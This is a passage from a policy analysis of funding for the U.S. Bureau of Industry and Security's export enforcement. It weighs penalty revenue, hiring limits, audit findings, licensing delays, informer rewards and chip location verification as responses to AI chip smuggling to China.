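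For calendar 2025, BIS reports about $324 million in penalties, made up of $108 million in administrative penalties and $216 million in criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution. It calls this an 18-fold increase from $16 million in 2024, although the rounded figures give a factor of about 20. Two cases account for roughly three-quarters of the 2025 total. Cadence Design Systems, which had sold chip design technology to a Chinese military university, received a $95.3 million civil penalty and a $78.5 million criminal fine. A man convicted in a case about helicopter parts sent to the Philippines had to forfeit $70.2 million.

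Without those two cases, the fiscal 2025 total falls from $279 million to about $35 million, or 40 cents for every dollar that Export Enforcement received. The announced amounts may also overstate what the government collected. BIS suspended half of Cadence's civil penalty until the company paid its criminal fine, and the defendant ordered to forfeit $70 million may not have that much.

None of the cases the bureau lists for fiscal 2025 concerned AI chips. The list stops at the end of September, so a chip case in the last three months of 2025 could still account for some of the calendar-year total. BIS imposed over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, but $252 million of that came from one settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment rather than AI chips.

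Large settlements do not happen every year. BIS says that each agent has generated an average of more than $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012. At that rate, even 100 agents would generate $330 million a year, slightly more than the total for 2025, so a few exceptional years must account for most of the penalties. They include 2018, when the Chinese telecoms company ZTE received penalties of $1.19 billion. In fiscal 2024, by contrast, BIS took in about $11.5 million in civil penalties and criminal fines, or 13% of what Export Enforcement cost.

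An average is also a poor guide to what an additional agent would bring in, because the bureau presumably gives its existing agents the most promising corporate cases first. Large penalties require a defendant with money and a U.S. business to protect, and many chip smugglers use shell companies that can disappear. BIS replies that the current caseload keeps agents from pursuing violations they already know about, and that large penalties would become more frequent with more agents. It may be right. A single corporate settlement over AI servers on the scale of the Super Micro allegations could cover the requested increase many times over, but such windfalls would be occasional, and an appropriator can't plan a budget around them.

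BIS would not keep the money from penalties. Federal agencies must generally pay what they collect into the Treasury unless Congress lets them keep it. The paragraph that funds BIS lets it retain payments for materials or services it provides, but doesn't mention penalties. The CJS subcommittee therefore has to find the full $450 million within its own spending limit, however much the agents bring in. This does not contradict Lutnick, whose claim is about revenue for the country.

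### The cost beside the harm

The national security argument does not depend on the fines. Anyone who thinks these chips could give China a military advantage will find the cost of more enforcement low. The request would add $179 million a year, about 7% of the value of the servers in the Super Micro indictment alone. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is comparable to the total that xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, opened the December hearing by saying that the door to China "must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

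Whether the new staff would be worth the extra cost depends on how much more smuggling they would prevent, which nobody has estimated. Blocked buyers may also find chips elsewhere, in which case China would lose less computing power than BIS intercepts. Advocates can answer that the new staff would not need to stop much smuggling to justify their cost, since preventing a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total would keep 66,000 H100-equivalents out of China.

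Kamlager-Dove supported the money, but she said in June 2025 that export controls alone would not win the AI race, and the same budget request would have cut the National Science Foundation's funding for chip research by 54%. The same annual spending bill funds both the foundation and BIS, so paying for more agents may leave appropriators less money for research that would have helped American companies stay ahead.

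Underfunding enforcement is a bad way to settle a dispute over the export controls themselves. Some companies and experts reject the controls altogether, Axios reported, because they shut American firms out of a huge market and push China to develop its own chips. If they are right, better enforcement would do more damage. But under weak enforcement, companies that obey the rules would still lose their Chinese sales, while smugglers would go on supplying the same customers.

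## The case that money is not the main limit

Several of the bureau's critics want it to have more money but doubt that money would solve its main problems. Kamlager-Dove backed a larger budget in 2025, but in April 2026 she blamed much of the bureau's "dysfunction" on its leaders' distrust of career staff (quoted in her office's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck*, 2026). Others point to the administration's China policy, the difficulty of hiring quickly, the neglect of licensing, or cheaper tools that BIS has yet to use.

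### What policy permits

Hiring more agents would not stop sales that BIS has licensed. At the July 2026 hearing on the bureau's budget, Kessler confirmed that H200 chips had begun shipping to China, less than three months after Lutnick told senators that Nvidia had sold none there. Kessler called the quantity very small, but BIS had approved about $10 billion in licences, according to Legis1 (2026). If Nvidia made all the sales these licences allow, China would legally receive chips worth four times as much as the servers in the Super Micro indictment.

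Members of both parties also objected that the administration was holding back controls to protect its trade talks with Beijing. By Miller & Chevalier's count, BIS added 143 parties to the Entity List in 2025, the last in October, and none in the first half of 2026. In September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties, but less than two months later it suspended this "Affiliates Rule" until November 2026 because of the negotiations.

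The freeze deprives investigators of a quick remedy, because a listing binds every exporter at once, while a prosecution can take years and may reach only one seller. The freeze matters less for AI chips than it did in July, because the November rule requires a licence for most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, whether or not the buyer is on the list.

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, asked about Blackwell, Nvidia's more advanced line of chips, which BIS has not allowed to be sold to China. The bureau's May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries let firms keep operating chips they had already bought. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, took this as a sign that American companies had been selling to such subsidiaries illegally (*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China*, 2026). If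 that is right, an agent who traced the chips to a data centre in Malaysia might be unable to get them switched off.

The administration replies that smuggling continues regardless of what BIS licenses. The servers in the Super Micro case, which Kessler cited in his testimony, were unlicensed. Permitting H200 sales does not legalise Blackwell sales. Policy has also tightened since the hearing. In its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

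This is a good reason to fund agents whether licensing policy is strict or loose. But how much computing power China ends up with depends partly on how much of that $10 billion in licences Nvidia uses.

### Hiring and training hundreds of people

The 2027 request would add 370 enforcement positions in one year. Export Enforcement took eleven years to add 76, growing from 171 in fiscal 2013 to 247 in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). BIS did hire quickly after Congress gave it extra money in 2022 because of the war in Ukraine, creating 57 temporary posts and later moving 56 of them into vacant permanent positions. But those 57 posts were less than a sixth of the number it now proposes to add, and 52 of BIS's 585 positions were still empty at the end of fiscal 2024.

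In 2026, Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth* reported a Bloomberg analysis finding that BIS had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19% of its staff. Those figures imply that about 430 remained. To fill all 1,077 positions in the request, BIS would have to hire roughly 650 people, more than it then employed. The gap has probably narrowed since, because the bureau began recruiting agents and overseas officers after its budget rose in January.

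Some of those who left were the people best placed to train recruits. According to Reuters, in August 2025 the acting director of the Office of Export Enforcement was retiring, and BIS had not filled vacancies for export control officers in China. Basic training for federal criminal investigators takes about three months, and new agents still have most of export law to learn after that. New analysts can also face a wait for security clearance. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), by the Commerce Department's inspector general, found that some analysts cannot search certain export databases until they are cleared, so experienced colleagues have to extract the data for them. It also says a case generally takes four to five years to investigate and close, so an agent hired in 2027 might not finish a first case until 2031.

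The shutdown and the late 2026 law delayed recruitment, and the current stopgap is delaying it again. Money that is available until expended would help, because BIS could carry it into fiscal 2028 if hiring ran late. The House bill provides $180 million on those terms, about the same as the $179 million increase requested for enforcement. The Senate's $94 million would cover about half of that increase. But salaries recur every year, so the carried-over money would only delay the need for a permanently larger budget.

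There is also evidence that BIS can cope with losing staff. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures, Lawyer Says* (2025) cites lawyers who said in May 2025 that the departures had not necessarily reduced enforcement. Indictments also rose that year. Slow hiring is a better argument for spreading the funding increase over two or three years than for refusing it.

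The inspector general's findings raise the question of whether BIS can manage the work that new staff would produce. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June, examined 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. The auditors found 99 still open in the bureau's case system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. In most of the other 76, someone had done the check but a specialist had not submitted the result for approval, and half of the 76 had been open more than a year. As a result, BIS failed to open five investigative leads, and in 13 cases it left Chinese parties off the watch list it uses to screen licence applications.

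The goods subject to the 23 missed checks were worth only $1.75 million, so they cannot have included many AI servers. It is more worrying that the bureau's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The case system doesn't send reminders, and supervisors had to look up each check by hand.

The earlier audit, published in May, covered checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Eight specialists chose which shipments to inspect by searching millions of records, mostly by hand. One looked back 12 months and another up to five years, and one did not know the bureau's targeting guide. Of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed, 111 lacked supporting records in the case system. The inspector general had reported similar faults in 2020.

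Some of these failures do come from a lack of money. BIS told the auditors that it had only 11 export control officers in that period and that better analytical software depended on funding. It also said that nearly 20% of the checks on Russia and Belarus found a violation or a buyer it could not verify. The 57 analysts in the 2027 request would join the office that employs the export control officers, according to Sheppard Mullin.

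Written procedures cost little, and BIS rejected a recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, saying a target would push officers to rush. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General replied that choosing shipments systematically matters more when staff are scarce. BIS agreed to both recommendations in the June audit, but it disputed that its enforcement had been inadequate and blamed weaknesses on the previous administration. If BIS does not fix how it follows up on checks, 40 more overseas officers will mostly add to the backlog of unprocessed results.

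### Licences and advice for exporters

Exporters and their lawyers complain that BIS is spending on punishment while neglecting the services that help companies comply. GAO found that the licensing arm had 217 positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024, while Export Enforcement grew by 44%. Thousands of license applications were stuck in August 2025, according to Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025). Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, blamed prolonged delays for lost sales and disrupted supply chains.

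Advice has become scarcer too. Sheppard Mullin cites reports that BIS told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. In *Mind the Gap*, a November analysis from CSIS and the University of Georgia on ways to keep the burden on exporters manageable, Powers (2026) writes that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

Poor guidance matters to enforcement because some violations begin with a misreading of the rules. BIS said compliance staff at Applied Materials had "incorrectly" used a test from customs law to decide whether equipment assembled in South Korea needed an American licence. The company paid $252 million. In June 2026, BIS fined the German manufacturer Bosch about $36 million and said its small American compliance team had lacked the expertise to deal with a new rule. Better guidance might have prevented some of those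 shipments at far less cost than an investigation. It would not stop smugglers who know they are breaking the law. Confusion also does not fully explain the Applied Materials case, because the company had moved the work abroad to avoid losing a customer's business.

Kessler told the committee in July that the old approach had been too lenient. He said that BIS had been "rubber-stamping" licences, even for sensitive technology, and that many companies had treated penalties as a cost of doing business. Even the engineers he requested for the licensing arm would mainly support enforcement.

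A bigger budget would not necessarily speed up licensing. Tom's Hardware reports that Kessler insisted on examining nearly every application himself. That limits how many decisions BIS can make, however many officers it hires. More than 20 people familiar with the bureau described tight control by senior officials and a lack of policy direction, as well as staff losses, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Congress has tried other remedies. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a bill that would set up technical advisory committees to help with licensing. For fiscal 2026, Senate appropriators directed BIS to keep educating exporters, especially small and medium-sized firms.

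### Rewards for informers

An employee who sees a false customer name on an order may know more than an agent could discover in months. Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, wrote the July 2025 amendment on cash rewards for tips. It became a directive in the Senate committee's report, *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025). Under the directive, the Commerce Department must submit a plan within 120 days of the bill's enactment, covering who would qualify, how the department would protect informers and what the programme would cost. The directive does not create the programme itself. BIS would pay only after a tip led to a successful enforcement action.

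If the final 2026 law carried over the directive, the plan was due on 23 May 2026. Rounds introduced a similar proposal as a separate bill in April 2025. BIS may not need the directive or the bill to begin, because its appropriation already covers awards to informers, as does the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft for fiscal 2027.

The cost of rewarding informers would depend on the size of the rewards and who pays for them. At 10% of the penalty, for example, an informer in a case as large as Applied Materials would receive about $25 million, more than a tenth of the bureau's 2026 budget. BIS doesn't keep the penalties it imposes, so a generous scheme would need its own fund or a law letting the bureau pay rewards out of penalties. Someone would also have to read the tips, protect the people who sent them and investigate. Agents already have more leads than they can pursue, and rewards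 would bring them more leads as well as better ones.

### Chips that report their location

Location verification would help establish where a chip is. A server at a known site sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip returns an answer that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round-trip time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away along the cable, which rules out mainland China. A slow answer proves much less, because the network might be congested.

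Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025, and Huizenga introduced a House version. As introduced, the act would have required location verification on controlled AI chips within 180 days of enactment and required exporters to report suspected diversion to BIS. Chipmakers would bear most of the cost of developing the feature, while the government would need secure systems to handle the reports and people to assess them.

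Using software to check chips' locations would save officers some routine visits and direct them to suspicious sites, but it could not replace the officers. A chip that stopped responding might have broken down or gone to China, and an agent would have to find out which. A chip's location also does not reveal who is renting it. Chips already in smugglers' hands may never receive the necessary software.

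### Why the Senate committee proposed less for 2026

The Senate committee published no specific reason for giving BIS $211 million in fiscal 2026 instead of the $303 million requested. Its report states the amount and the increase over 2025, followed by instructions about exporter outreach, Russia and other subjects. The only explanation covers the whole bill, which the committee says balances competing priorities within "a constrained Federal budget".

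Neither of the subcommittee's leaders suggested that BIS had no use for more money. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, the senior Democrat, couldn't recall the funding figure when a reporter asked in July 2025 but called it "a healthy amount", according to Export Compliance Daily.

Competition from other programmes is the most likely explanation for the BIS figure. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, opens by rejecting the President's proposed cuts to scientific research. Restoring that money left less for everything else in the bill. The committee also complained that the Commerce Department had failed to provide a substantive spending plan for 2025. In response, it restricted the department's freedom to move money between accounts, but it did not connect the complaint to the BIS figure.
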